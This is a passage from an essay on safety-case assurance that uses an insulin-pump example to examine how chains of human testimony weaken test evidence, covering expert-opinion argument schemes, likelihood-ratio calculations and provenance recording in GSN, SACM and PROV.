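In the pump example, the conclusion drawn from formal verification depends on what people think of the analysts as well as on the proof, although formal verification probably looks less dependent on people than any other evidence in the table. The premise is that formal verification shows that a dose above maxDose will not occur. Yuan and Kelly recognise that such work is complex and prone to error. As with the tests, they suggest answering the question of whether it was done properly with an argument from authority, such as the analysts' experience.

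The answer "Our testers have fifteen years' experience" is also incomplete as an argument from authority. The scheme for expert opinion needs two premises, that the source is an expert and that the source asserts p, and this answer supplies only the first. Somebody still has to state that the testers performed these tests properly. That statement is about what happened on certain days, so the assessor should put the witness questions to whoever makes it. Experience is no better evidence of what a tester did than it was of which build the engineer installed, and an experienced tester might even be more inclined to skip a repeat test that has never failed.

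The same point arises in a dispute among philosophers about expert opinion. Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that expert opinion is weak evidence, because studies have found experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Markus Seidel objected that Mizrahi was taking the word of experts about those studies. Mizrahi replied that he was relying on the experiments, not on anyone's opinion, so he only had to trust the researchers as professionals who follow procedures. Botting finds this defence fragile because people can cite an experiment as their reason only if they have grounds for believing that it took place, and Mizrahi's grounds are the researchers' reports.

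A developer who says "we are relying on 400 tests, not on opinions" is in the same position as Mizrahi. Mizrahi's distinction is still useful, because an assessor can accept the testers' numbers while ignoring their opinions about the pump. To accept the numbers, the assessor needs confidence that the testers followed the procedure, and a dated installation record or a colleague who was present would support that much better than a CV.

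### Trusting one source through another

The assessor may never meet the engineer who ran the tests, and may trust the engineer only because the quality manager signed the report. Parsons, Atkinson and colleagues devised schemes for this sort of situation in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning about Trust* (2014). They had software agents in mind, though most of their examples are about people and restaurants.

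Some argument theorists distinguish trusting someone because of their expertise from trusting them because of their position. An employee of New York's transit authority is a good source on the subway while they have the job. Someone who retires after forty years of writing train schedules keeps the expertise but loses the authority that came with the job. A quality manager's signature seems to count mostly because of the manager's position.

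Parsons and colleagues call the basic scheme for intermediaries direct propagation: if A trusts B and B trusts C, A may decide to trust C. It often combines trust in someone to do a task (functional trust) with trust in someone's recommendations (referral trust). Bob may be an excellent judge of mechanics and unable to change a tyre. With the assessor as A, the quality manager as B and the engineer as C, the six critical questions become:

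1. Does the assessor trust the quality manager?
2. Does the assessor know that the quality manager trusts the engineer?
3. Is the quality manager a trustworthy judge of other people's work?
4. Has the quality manager established that the engineer is trustworthy for this kind of work?
5. Would the harm from misplaced trust be small enough to discount?
6. If the assessor trusts the quality manager only on other people's recommendation, is the whole chain short enough?

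The second and fourth questions are awkward for many signatures, because a manager can sign a report without knowing who ran the tests. The fifth is more awkward still, because Parsons and colleagues word their questions so that the scheme gives a plausible argument if every answer is yes, and for a possible insulin overdose the answer to the fifth must be no. Read strictly, the scheme could never be enough for the evidence that matters most. Their sixth question sets no maximum length for a chain. Length may matter less than whether anyone can check the links, since a chain of five people who all kept records could be safer than a chain of two who kept none.

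In another of their schemes, co-citation, A and C both trust B, and C also trusts D, so A may decide to trust D. A device maker might choose a laboratory this way because a competitor that trusts some of the same suppliers uses it. Parsons and colleagues report that co-citation agrees well with people's intuitions about whom to trust, but this doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. If three firms each use a laboratory because the other two do, none of them may have checked its work.

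### A question set for the pump chain

These schemes suggest a few questions for each reporting link in the pump example.

| Link | Why this person might know | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer runs the tests | Was present | Were you at the bench for every run, and if not, who was? How did you find out which build was installed? Did anything happen that the log doesn't record? |
| A script writes the log | Its author is an expert on the script but may have been absent | Where does the script get maxDose? Who else has checked the rule for "pass"? How do you know that this version of the script ran? |
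| A test lead summarises the log | Saw the logs and chose what to count | How many runs started? Why did you leave out twelve, and had you seen their results when you decided? Did the engineer have any doubts that the summary omits? |
| A quality manager signs the summary | Holds a position of authority | What does your signature confirm? What did you look at before signing? What would have made you refuse? |
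| A safety engineer cites the report | Read the report, or should have | Did you read the report or copy from a summary? Which sentence supports this claim? Does the report have any reservations that the safety case leaves out? |

Few of these questions can be answered with a plain yes. Botting remarks that when people doubt a source's honesty, it doesn't help if the source replies "Yes, I am trustworthy". The source's past record helps, as does the evidence behind the statement. An endorsement from someone else can also help, but it must itself rest on one of these two. An assessor can ask for the evidence with "How did you find out which build was installed?" If the engineer read the version number off the pump's screen, the assessor can ask for a photograph or look at the same screen on another pump. If a colleague told the engineer, the assessor has found another person whose testimony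 the claim depends on.

The answers are testimony too, so the regress from the previous section remains. But a detailed answer gives the assessor more to compare with other records, and a detailed false answer is harder to keep consistent.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the assessor asks how many runs started and the developer doesn't reply. Theorists disagree about whether the argument has then failed. In 2002 Reed and Walton held that asking a critical question shifts the burden of proof back to whoever made the argument, and that the argument is suspended until they answer. The alternative is that a question has no effect until the challenger backs it with a reason. *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) favours this view because it starts from default trust, much as Reid and Coady did.

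Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, propose that whether a challenger needs evidence to question an expert's testimony depends on the question. Anyone who cites an expert assumes that the expert is credible, is in the right field, said something that implies the conclusion and had evidence for it. Asking about any of these assumptions is enough to weaken the argument. A challenger who doubts the expert's honesty, or suspects that other experts disagree, has to produce some evidence. Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, treats the claim that the expert had evidence as an assumption that the arguer must support, and dishonesty and disagreement as exceptions that the challenger must support.

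This seems fair in ordinary conversation, where nobody should have to prove their honesty. It works less well in a safety review, because the developer usually holds the records that would reveal dishonesty. The assessor can partly avoid this problem by rewording an accusation as a request for evidence. If the assessor asks "Did you hide any failed runs?", the developer can ask what the accusation is based on. But on Walton and Gordon's account, the developer has to answer "What shows that the summary includes every run?"

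Even when the challenger must bring evidence, people disagree about how much. Walton and Gordon compare two legal theories, using a lawsuit over a fall on a dark staircase. The building's owner claims to have posted a letter warning that the lights were broken, and the law presumes that a properly addressed, stamped and posted letter arrived. Under the "bursting bubble" theory of Thayer and Wigmore, any contrary evidence defeats the presumption, so it may be enough for the injured man to say that he checks his post daily and never got the letter. Under the theory of Morgan and McCormick, he must show that it is more likely than not that the letter never came. Walton and Gordon consider the choice unsettled and suggest that some presumptions may be stronger than others.

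Assessors may similarly presume that a signed test report is accurate. If an assessor finds 412 files on the log server but the report mentions 400, the developer would bear the burden at once under the bursting-bubble theory. Under the other theory, the assessor would have to keep presuming the report accurate until they showed that it was probably wrong, which could be impossible without access to the twelve runs. The first approach looks better for a serious hazard, since the developer can explain a discrepancy far more easily than an outsider can prove its cause.

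The opposite danger is that the questions never stop. Reed and Walton call this the completeness problem. After getting answers to all six expert questions, a challenger can ask narrower ones about bias or conscientiousness, and then still narrower ones. Reed and Walton leave open when the arguer may stop answering. Even a full set of answers does not guarantee a good argument. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, judges the schemes by whether they lead people to justified opinions, and concludes in a related paper that many are fallacious by that standard.

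Walton thinks questioning experts is better than either trusting them or rejecting them outright. He recommends accepting what an expert says provisionally, asking about any doubts, as a patient might with a doctor, and being ready to withdraw the acceptance. He thinks people find this difficult because an expert's status makes questions seem presumptuous, and junior assessors may well feel the same about questioning a famous laboratory. In his book *Wrong*, David Freedman concluded that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be false, but Walton points out that even Freedman called it "reckless and dangerous" to discard expertise.

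After provisional acceptance, the assessor must still decide how much an unanswered question should lower their confidence. Carneades could not determine this in 2014 because, as Walton acknowledges, it had no method for working out how far one argument should strengthen or weaken another.

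## How reporting errors limit what a test result can show

Probability theory gives one way to calculate how much doubts about a report should lower an assessor's confidence. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the assessor's confidence unchanged. A ratio of 99 multiplies the odds on the claim by 99, so an assessor who started at even odds ends up 99% sure.

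### One report of one test

Let *a* be the chance that the tests end in a pass if the system is safe, and *b* the chance if it is not. For someone who watched the tests pass, the likelihood ratio is *a*/*b*. Someone who reads the report has only a statement that they passed. Let *h* be the chance that the reporter states a pass if the tests passed, and *f* the chance if they did not. The second case includes tests that failed, were abandoned or were never run, so *f* covers fabrication as well as honest error.

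A reported pass can come about in two ways. If the system is safe, the tests may pass and the reporter may pass this on, with probability *ha*, or the tests may not pass and the reporter may write "pass" anyway, with probability *f*(1 − *a*). The same reasoning applies to an unsafe system, with *b* in place of *a*. So the likelihood ratio of a reported pass is

[ha + f(1 − a)] / [hb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01, so that the tests alone have a ratio of 99. Suppose also that *h* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.05. The top line is then 0.9801 + 0.0005 = 0.9806, the bottom line is 0.0099 + 0.0495 = 0.0594, and the ratio is about 16.5. An assessor who started at even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 5.7%, instead of the 1% implied by the tests alone. The ratio drops because, if the system is unsafe, a reported pass is five times as likely to be a misreported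 non-pass (0.0495) as a real pass (0.0099).

A better test barely improves the ratio for the reader. Cutting *b* to 0.001 raises the ratio from 99 to 990 for someone watching the test, but only from 16.5 to 19.3 for the reader. As long as *h* is larger than *f*, the numerator can't exceed *h* and the denominator can't fall below *f*, so even a perfect test can't raise the reader's ratio above *h*/*f*, which is 19.8 here. With the original test, a reporter who passes on every real pass (*h* = 1) raises the ratio only to 16.6, whereas cutting *f* to 0.01 raises it to 49.5.

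The same reporter's errors weaken a reported non-pass much less than a reported pass. A reported non-pass has a ratio of about 48 in favour of the system being unsafe, because this reporter rarely turns a pass into a non-pass.

### Longer chains

For a chain of reports, the two probabilities that come out of one link take the place of *a* and *b* at the next. With identical links, the figures are:

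| Reporting links | Chance of a reported pass if safe | Chance if unsafe | Ratio | Ratio with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 99 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.059 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 0.972 | 0.106 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.149 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The pump's testimony chain has five links, though nobody knows their error rates.

Researchers in the 1960s called reasoning through several uncertain steps "cascaded inference" (Schum, 2013, *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*). David Schum did much of the mathematical work on it and credits the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who was charting such chains of reasoning by 1913. Schum and Jay Kadane also analysed 395 items of evidence about the robbery and murder for which a court convicted Sacco and Vanzetti in 1921. They classed 231 as ancillary, meaning that they bore on the strength of other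 evidence and not directly on what the prosecution had to prove. If safety cases are at all similar, a diagram that shows only the test reports leaves out much of the evidence.

The formula above is a special case of one that Schum and Martin give for a single witness in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*. They call *h* the hit probability and *f* the false-positive probability, terms from signal detection theory. They also show that the ratio *a*/*b* isn't enough to determine a report's evidential value, because reports of rare events need more credible sources. Suppose the test bench breaks down so often that even a safe pump completes an endurance test only 9.9% of the time, and an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. A pass observed directly would still have a ratio of 99, but a pass reported by the same reporter as before would have a ratio of only 2.8.

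### What the numbers assume

The formula treats *h* and *f* as the same whether or not the system is safe. Schum and Martin let them differ in a fuller version and found that seemingly minor differences can have a large effect. An unsafe system is more likely to produce many failures, and a test lead might be more tempted to explain away a failure when there are many. If *f* is 0.05 for a safe system but 0.10 for an unsafe one, the ratio for a single link falls from 16.5 to 9.

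The table depends above all on the people in a chain making errors independently. If three people make errors only on the same occasions, perhaps because they all rely on one wrong label, the chain is about as reliable as a chain with one person. The table also depends on each person only passing on what they received. A quality manager who opens the log and counts the runs does something more useful and is closer to a second witness.

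A second witness can restore much of the evidence's lost strength. If two people with the same error rates watch the same tests and independently report a pass, the ratio is about 79. It can't exceed 99, however many witnesses report, because they all watched the same tests. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) works out ratios for several unreliable sources that confirm or contradict each other.

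Multiplying 16.5 by 16.5 would give 272, which is stronger evidence than the tests could give someone who had watched them. People seem to make roughly this mistake. When 20 people in Schum and Martin's experiment judged evidence as a whole, they gave about as much weight to a second witness who repeated the first one's testimony as they gave to the first. The second witness counted for less when the researchers asked them to estimate the probabilities for each step and combined those estimates with the formulas. This gives assessors some reason to estimate *h* and *f* separately instead of judging a stack of reports by its overall impression.

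### One person reporting two tests

Now suppose two different tests each have a ratio of 99, and their results are independent. For simplicity, suppose also that a reporter has a 5% chance of writing "pass" whatever the result, and otherwise reports accurately. One reported pass then has a ratio of 16.6. If a different person reports each test, the two reports together have a ratio of about 277.

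If the same person reports both tests, the ratio is only 19.6. The second test adds almost nothing because the main worry is that this person writes "pass" regardless of the result, and a second "pass" from them does nothing to remove that worry. However many more tests they report, the ratio cannot exceed 20. This is true even if the two tests use completely different methods and appear on separate branches of a safety case diagram.

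Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a similar problem in terms of doubt. If an assessor is 95% confident in a claim because of testing and 90% confident because of static analysis, the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two items are independent, the doubts can be multiplied to give 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor knows nothing about how they are related, the only guaranteed confidence is the 95% from testing alone. One reason to use the lower figure is that both results came through the same reporter.

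### Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network

Shared errors can come from the specification as well as from reporters. Bloomfield and Rushby examine the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passes or fails, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram whose arrows show how uncertain quantities depend on each other, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. In their network, the system and the oracle both depend on the specification, and the test result depends on the system and the oracle. An error in the specification can therefore make both the system and the oracle wrong, so the test may not reveal the fault.

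They give the specification a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the system also has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is wrong, the system has a 50% chance of being correct and the oracle only a 2% chance. On their figures, a correct system passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Passing the tests therefore raises the probability that the system is correct only from 98.5% to 99.49%.

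Bloomfield and Rushby then require good evidence, before testing begins, that the specification is testable. Such evidence makes a sound oracle more likely, so the chance that an incorrect system passes falls to 13.33% and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

The probabilities printed in their report give an incorrect system about a 14% chance of passing, not the published 33%, and about 8% with the testability requirement, not 13%. Both published results match exactly if a bad oracle passes an incorrect system 86% of the time, but the printed table has 30%. Somebody probably entered or copied the table incorrectly. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about the oracle still holds, since the requirement cuts the risk by almost half on the printed probabilities and by more than half on the published results. They also say that they "plucked from the air" the numbers in the example.

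The network does not represent the possibility that someone misreports the result. Elsewhere in their method, Bloomfield and Rushby separate a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", which states what it means for the system. They normally treat the measured claim as certain given the evidence, though they allow assessors to estimate its probability separately. When a test report comes from people the assessor has never met, doubts about their testimony belong in that estimate.

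### Choosing which chain to open

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Schum used it on likelihood ratios and found that large changes to an input sometimes barely affected the ratio, while tiny changes could alter it drastically.

This calculation can help an assessor who has time to check only one link. Suppose a chain has two links, both with *h* at 0.99, but with *f* at 0.05 for the test lead and 0.01 for the quality manager. The ratio for the whole chain is about 14. Removing all doubt about the manager's link raises the ratio to 16.5, while removing all doubt about the test lead's link raises it to 49.5, so the assessor should check the test lead's link.

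Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, extend the idea to people and equipment that appear in several branches of a safety case. They did this work because someone discovered, after a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but a safety case drawn as a tree does not link those tests. Hobbs and colleagues therefore attached details such as the author, approver, equipment and time of approval to the evidence in a case for a train control system. The case was realistic but artificial, with 105 nodes, 42 of them evidence.

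The program flagged a 29-page report because the approver, Jane Green, had approved it 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission. It then lowered confidence in everything she had approved, and confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68% because she had approved almost all the verification reports. The warning is weak, since plenty of people could review 29 pages in that time. The top claim's dependence on her approvals is more informative, because it would exist even if she had taken a week. It gives an assessor a reason to look at her work first, without implying that she did anything wrong.

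Hobbs and colleagues compare confidence values with one another instead of relying on their absolute size, so poor initial estimates do less damage. They admit that people could easily get around the timing check, for example by leaving a report unread for a couple of days before approving it.

### When calculated confidence goes wrong

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case. The proposals usually included a worked example with a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, nine of the twelve proposals gave implausible answers.

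In one example, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from 89% to 86%. Nobody who distrusts the list that much should be so confident in the system. In another, one hazard had very poor evidence and twenty had good evidence, and the technique accepted the argument. Merging nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one led the technique to reject the argument, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

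A third example concerns testimony directly. An analyst using the technique, part of the evidential-reasoning tool EviCA, must say whether there is information on the competence of the people behind a hazard log. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one compiling the log and the other independently verifying it. That record is information about competence, so an analyst could truthfully say yes and conclude that the log was highly trustworthy.

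Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results because they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument logically sound. Someone with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would already have rejected the argument. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the hardest decision to people, and their method can still give odd answers. In the example with testing and static analysis, they multiply the combined 99.5% by 90% confidence that the two are suitably independent, which gives 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though an assessor who doubts the independence could still rely on the tests.

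Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that such techniques need. The same objection applies to *h* and *f*, so a ratio of 16.5 is no basis for approving a pump. The formula is more useful for working out how good a reporter would have to be. If a safety case needs a test report with a ratio of 1,000, *f* can't be above 0.001, however good the tests are. To be 95% confident of that from the reporter's record alone, an assessor would need to see the reporter correctly report about 3,000 non-passes in a row. With only 30, *f* could still be nearly 10%. Few assessors will ever have a record that long, so a case that needs a ratio that high also needs evidence that doesn't pass through the same reporter.

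## Recording who did the work in argument notations

An assessor can tell that two test reports came through the same person only if someone recorded that person's name. Hobbs and colleagues had to attach authors and approvers to the evidence in their train control case before their program could work out how much depended on Jane Green. Neither GSN nor the claims-argument-evidence notation has a symbol for authors or approvers.

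### What a plain GSN solution leaves out

The pump's GSN diagram has only a pointer to Test report 17. The names of the engineer, test lead and quality manager are elsewhere, if anyone recorded them, as are the build number and the twelve excluded runs.

The data model for GSN adds very little. In *GSN and SACM*, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which publishes the GSN standard, defines a solution as a reference to an artifact (a document or other unit of data) plus one attribute, isPublic. That attribute controls whether other modules of the safety case may refer to the solution and does not record who wrote the document.

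Engineers can partly record who did the work using ordinary GSN symbols. Graydon quotes guidance that attaches a context symbol to a solution to clarify what a fault tree depends on. For the pump, the context symbol might contain "Test engineer ran 412 tests on build 42; test lead excluded 12". This adds one symbol to the diagram and lets an assessor see whom to question. But the note is another statement that the reader has to take on trust, because the diagram contains no reason to believe it.

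### A separate argument for confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument makes claims only about the system and its parts, and the confidence argument explains why the safety argument deserves belief. "The testers followed the procedure" is not a claim about the pump, so it has to go in the confidence argument.

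The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which are small, named black rectangles on the arrows of the GSN diagram. Each rectangle marks where the author has asserted, without arguing for it, that some smaller claims are enough to establish a larger one, that a piece of context is the right one, or that a solution is good enough for its claim. Hidden testimony is mostly behind assertions about solutions, so for the pump the important rectangle is on the arrow to "Test report 17".

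Hawkins and colleagues wanted the separation because engineers were putting anything that might bear on safety into a single argument. Such arguments grow large and rambling. Engineers leave out necessary parts without noticing and add other material "just in case", and reviewers struggle to find the weak points. In the same paper, Hawkins and colleagues list ways testing can mislead, such as testers not following the procedure, testers using the wrong version by mistake, and results getting corrupted between collection and analysis. A single argument has to cover these doubts alongside the hazards.

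A confidence argument about a solution covers whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate for the claim. For each, the author gives grounds for belief, identifies the gaps in knowledge (which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits) and argues that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap can be acceptable because filling it is unlikely to reveal a problem, or because any problem it revealed would make little difference to the rest of the case.

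Here is how the trustworthiness half might go for Test report 17:

- **Grounds.** A dated installation record shows build 42 on the bench, and the logs are on a server that the testers can't edit.
- **Gap.** Nobody except the test lead has looked at the twelve runs that stopped early.
- **Could it hide bad news?** The test lead blames the bench, which is plausible, but the logs might show something else.
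- **Would bad news matter?** Yes. A single dose above maxDose would make the claim false.

The gap is therefore unacceptable, and the developer has to address it. Hawkins and colleagues list four things the developer can change: the design, how people operate the system, the safety argument or the evidence for confidence. Opening the twelve logs would take the least work here. Adding a hardware limit on the dose would take far more, but the case would then depend less on the test lead.

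The method gives authors a place to record doubts about testimony, but it doesn't make them think of any. Hawkins and colleagues also use an insulin pump as their example, and they examine two gaps in the trustworthiness of its design document. The word processor might have corrupted the file, or the case might cite the wrong version. Neither gap concerns whether the document's writers described the pump correctly. The example is only an illustration, but a real author could easily consider only the same two gaps, and the critical questions about witnesses would help more than the template does.

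Hawkins and colleagues also expect that it will generally be easier to argue for the integrity of evidence than for its appropriateness. That is probably true when the worry is a corrupted file. It seems less true of a summary by an interested party, because an outsider can judge from the list of tests whether they cover normal use, but can't judge from the report whether it is complete. Their advice to check whether separate lines of argument share an underlying gap is more useful for hidden testimony. Several lines that rely on one person's reports would share such a gap.

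### Splitting the citation into steps

Another approach is to change how the argument cites evidence. Graydon and Holloway proposed a model of evidence citation along with their extension to GSN. Plain GSN combines the pump's whole citation in one circle, but applying their distinction between processes, information and documents would split it into two steps. The first goes from Test report 17 to the 400 results, and depends on the test lead having counted and copied correctly. The second goes from the results to the testing, and depends on the engineer having done the work as described.

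Assurance 2.0, the framework that Bloomfield and Rushby use, makes a different cut, with one step from the evidence to the measured claim and another from there to the useful claim. Either step can have side-claims, which are conditions that must hold for the step to work. For the pump, the two steps would look like this:

| Step | Claim it reaches | Side-claims |
|---|---|---|
| From Test report 17 to the measured claim | 400 tests of build 42 produced no dose above maxDose | The bench pump had build 42. The script used the dose limit in the requirement. The report omits no run that should count |
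| From the measured claim to the useful claim | The largest single dose the pump computes will not exceed maxDose | The tests cover the conditions that matter in use. The simulated sensor behaves like the real one |

Nearly all the testimony is now in the first row and the second is mostly about engineering, so an auditor could work on the first and a software specialist on the second. This arrangement also keeps the doubts in the same tree as the claims, where a reader is more likely to see them than in a separate confidence argument, but it makes the tree bigger.

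The weakness is that authors can skip the first row. If an author follows Bloomfield and Rushby's usual practice and takes the measured claim as certain, they have no particular reason to write down the side-claims about builds and missing runs. Even if they do, the side-claims contain no names unless somebody adds them.

### The artifact records in SACM

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards for the computer industry, has a standard data model for assurance cases that includes a place for names. Its *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2019) defines the kinds of record that a tool may store and how they connect. It has one part for arguments and another for artifacts. The artifact part is for annotating each evidence item with its provenance, which covers who produced it, when, by what activity and with what tools.

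The artifact part has seven main classes of record. The table applies them to the pump tests, with invented dates and version numbers.

| Class | What it records | Entries for Test report 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A unit of data, with a version and date | Test report 17 (version 1, 13 May). Raw log (12 May). Settings file containing maxDose (version 6). Pump software (build 42) |
| Property | A characteristic, either objective or a matter of judgement | Report: 400 tests, no dose above maxDose. Log: 412 runs started, 12 stopped early. Report: the 12 stopped runs were bench faults (judgement) |
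| Activity | A piece of work, with start and end times | Running the tests (12 May). Summarising the log (13 May). Reviewing the report (14 May) |
| Event | Something that happened to an artifact on a date | Signature of the report (14 May) |
| Participant | A person, organisation or tool | Test engineer. Script's author. Test script. Test lead. Quality manager |
| Technique | The method behind an artifact | Bench testing with a simulated sensor |
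| Resource | The place where an artifact is stored | File path of the report. Server address of the log |

These 19 entries convey little until relationships connect them. In SACM, a relationship is a record with a source, a target and a name that the user chooses. The pump annotation needs 13 relationships, grouped here by the person who would have to vouch for each.

| Who vouches for it | Relationships |
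|---|---|
| Test engineer | The test engineer *carried out* the test run. The test run *tested* build 42. The test run *followed* the bench technique |
| Script's author | The test run *used* version 6 of the settings file. The test script *wrote* the raw log |
| Test lead | The test lead *carried out* the summary. The summary *used* the raw log. The summary *produced* Test report 17 |
| Quality manager | The quality manager *carried out* the review. The review *examined* Test report 17. The signature *belongs to* Test report 17 |
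| Anyone who opens the files | Test report 17 *is at* its file path. The raw log *is at* its server address |

The record now contains both 412 and 400, so a reviewer or even a simple program could detect the difference. The annotation also links the report to a particular build and settings file. If someone later finds a wrong dose limit in version 6, the developer can search for every other test that used that version.

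The left-hand column of the second table isn't part of an ordinary SACM annotation. The standard has a class for the person who did the work but none for the person who says it was done, and these can be different people. For example, the test lead might fill in "the test run tested build 42" without having been at the bench. But a relationship in SACM is itself a kind of artifact record, so another relationship can start from it. An engineer could add "*stated by* the test engineer" to the record about build 42, and do the same for the other ten relationships that depend on somebody's word. OMG's definitions seem to allow this use, though OMG doesn't suggest it.

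The standard also makes versions, dates and times optional, so a nearly empty annotation can conform. A participant can be a tool, so an author can name the test script and leave out the person who wrote it. In this version, OMG defined diagram symbols for arguments but not for artifact records, so a reader who looks only at the diagram still sees a reference to a document.

An author can bring a doubt into the diagram through the argument part. SACM lets an author attach a claim to another claim, or to the connection between a claim and its evidence, for example to state how much confidence it deserves. This attached claim, called a metaClaim, serves roughly the same purpose as an assurance claim point. Authors can also declare the status of any claim. For the pump, the safety engineer could attach "The report omits no run that should count" to the connection between Test report 17 and its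 claim. The engineer could then declare it "needsSupport" to show readers that an argument is still missing, or "assumed" to show that the developer has decided to take the test lead's word. Each of these two statuses has its own symbol, and using either is more honest than leaving the claim out.

SACM can also record an artifact that doesn't exist yet. OMG's example is a hazard log that a supplier and a certifier agree on before the supplier has created it. For the pump, an assessor could use this to agree with the developer, before testing starts, on a raw log of every run, including the ones that stop early. The developer would then find it much harder to offer only a summary.

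### When one artifact "supports" another

Versions 2.0 to 2.3 of SACM include a relationship called AssertedArtifactSupport, in which one artifact supports another. It could connect the raw log to Test report 17, but OMG warns that the relationship can be ambiguous if it isn't clear which assertions are involved. "The log supports the report" might mean that the log shows the tests took place, that the test lead took the count from it, or that it confirms all 400 results. A log of 412 runs could support the report in the first two senses and still contain an overdose that the report leaves out.

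OMG recommends extracting explicit claims from the artifacts and connecting those claims. The safety engineer might write "The log contains 400 completed runs, none with a dose above maxDose" to support "400 tests produced no dose above maxDose". Anyone who writes the first sentence with the log open will probably wonder about the other twelve runs, whereas the vague version gives them no reason to.

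The warning was still in version 2.3, as OMG's marked-up copy shows. A draft annex, OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, removes the relationship and lets authors use the ordinary evidence relationship between two artifacts instead. This simplifies the model but doesn't seem to make the meaning clearer, because "The log is evidence for the report" has the same three readings.

### From the evidence metamodel to version 2.3

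SACM started as two data models, the Structured Assurance Evidence Metamodel and the Argumentation Metamodel. OMG finished both around mid-2010, then put them in one container without changing either much. Version 1.0 became a formal standard in January 2013, according to OMG's web page for the standard, *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026).

That version had classes for judging evidence as well as for describing it. OMG's issue record *Incorporate 7.2.10 EvidenceEvaluation (abstract) (p20) in a coherent way* (2011) covers one of these classes and made evaluations a type of evidence assertion. OMG's *Incorporate 11.1.2 Supports (p50) in a coherent way into merged SACM metamodel* (2011), another issue record, concerns a class for the support an evidence item provides.

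A working group drafted a fuller merger in Berlin in 2013, but it was too large for a minor release, so version 1.1 in 2015 mostly cleaned up terms and fixed logical problems. Version 2.0 brought the fuller integration in March 2018. Its ideas about artifacts and processes came partly from OPENCOSS, a European project on safety certification. Its artifact part has no dedicated class for evaluating evidence. An author can record a judgement in a Property or argue for it with claims, and claims seem better for testimony because other people can challenge them. A Property such as "the 12 stopped runs were bench faults" can be an unsupported opinion with no named author.

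Version 2.1 added the diagram symbols, and version 2.3, from October 2023, is still the formal version. OMG's marked-up text of version 2.3 has the same basic classes as the table above. In September 2026 OMG published a beta of version 2.4. The draft adds an address for the external document and a pointer to the relevant place inside it, so an annotation could refer to one paragraph of Test report 17. It also replaces an artifact's creation date with its release date, so anyone who wants to record when a report was written would have to do so separately, for example as an event.

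OMG's draft also allows several conflicting assessments of the same case. This could be useful for testimony, because an assessor who doesn't believe the test lead could record that next to the developer's more favourable view, and later readers would see both.

### Tools and data models that carry provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV, published in 2013, is a general model for recording where data came from. Its entities (things such as files), activities and agents correspond fairly closely to SACM's artifacts, activities and participants. The main difference is that PROV has fixed names for its relationships. A test log "was generated by" a test run, the run "was associated with" an engineer, and the engineer "acted on behalf of" a laboratory. SACM users choose their own names, so one company may write "carried out" where another writes "executed", and a program that searches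 both companies' records has to treat the two as equivalent.

PROV also provides a more direct way to record who is making a statement. Users can put a set of provenance statements in a bundle and then record the provenance of the bundle. The test lead's account of what happened on 12 May could be one bundle, attributed to the test lead, and the engineer's account could be another. If the two accounts name different builds, the assessor can ask why.

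GE Research built RACK (the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit) for a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to speed up software certification. RACK is a database for evidence from many tools, and its data model extends PROV with terms for things like requirements and tests. Its advantage over a diagram is that people can query it. In a database like RACK, one query can find every result that depends on a badly calibrated instrument, the problem that prompted Hobbs and colleagues' work, provided somebody recorded the equipment used for each result. RACK can also record the activity that put an item into the database, a further reporting link that most annotations would miss.

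Software can check some of these records. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) left open how a SACM record should refer to material outside the safety case, and a tool can't check that material without such a reference. *ACCESS* (2024) tackles this by recording the location, format and other details of outside engineering files, so that a tool can open them and test whether they meet set conditions. For the pump, a tool could open the raw log, count the runs and compare the total with the report. This would reveal the twelve missing runs even if nobody suspected the test lead. The tool could not check whether the simulated sensor was working, because no file records that.

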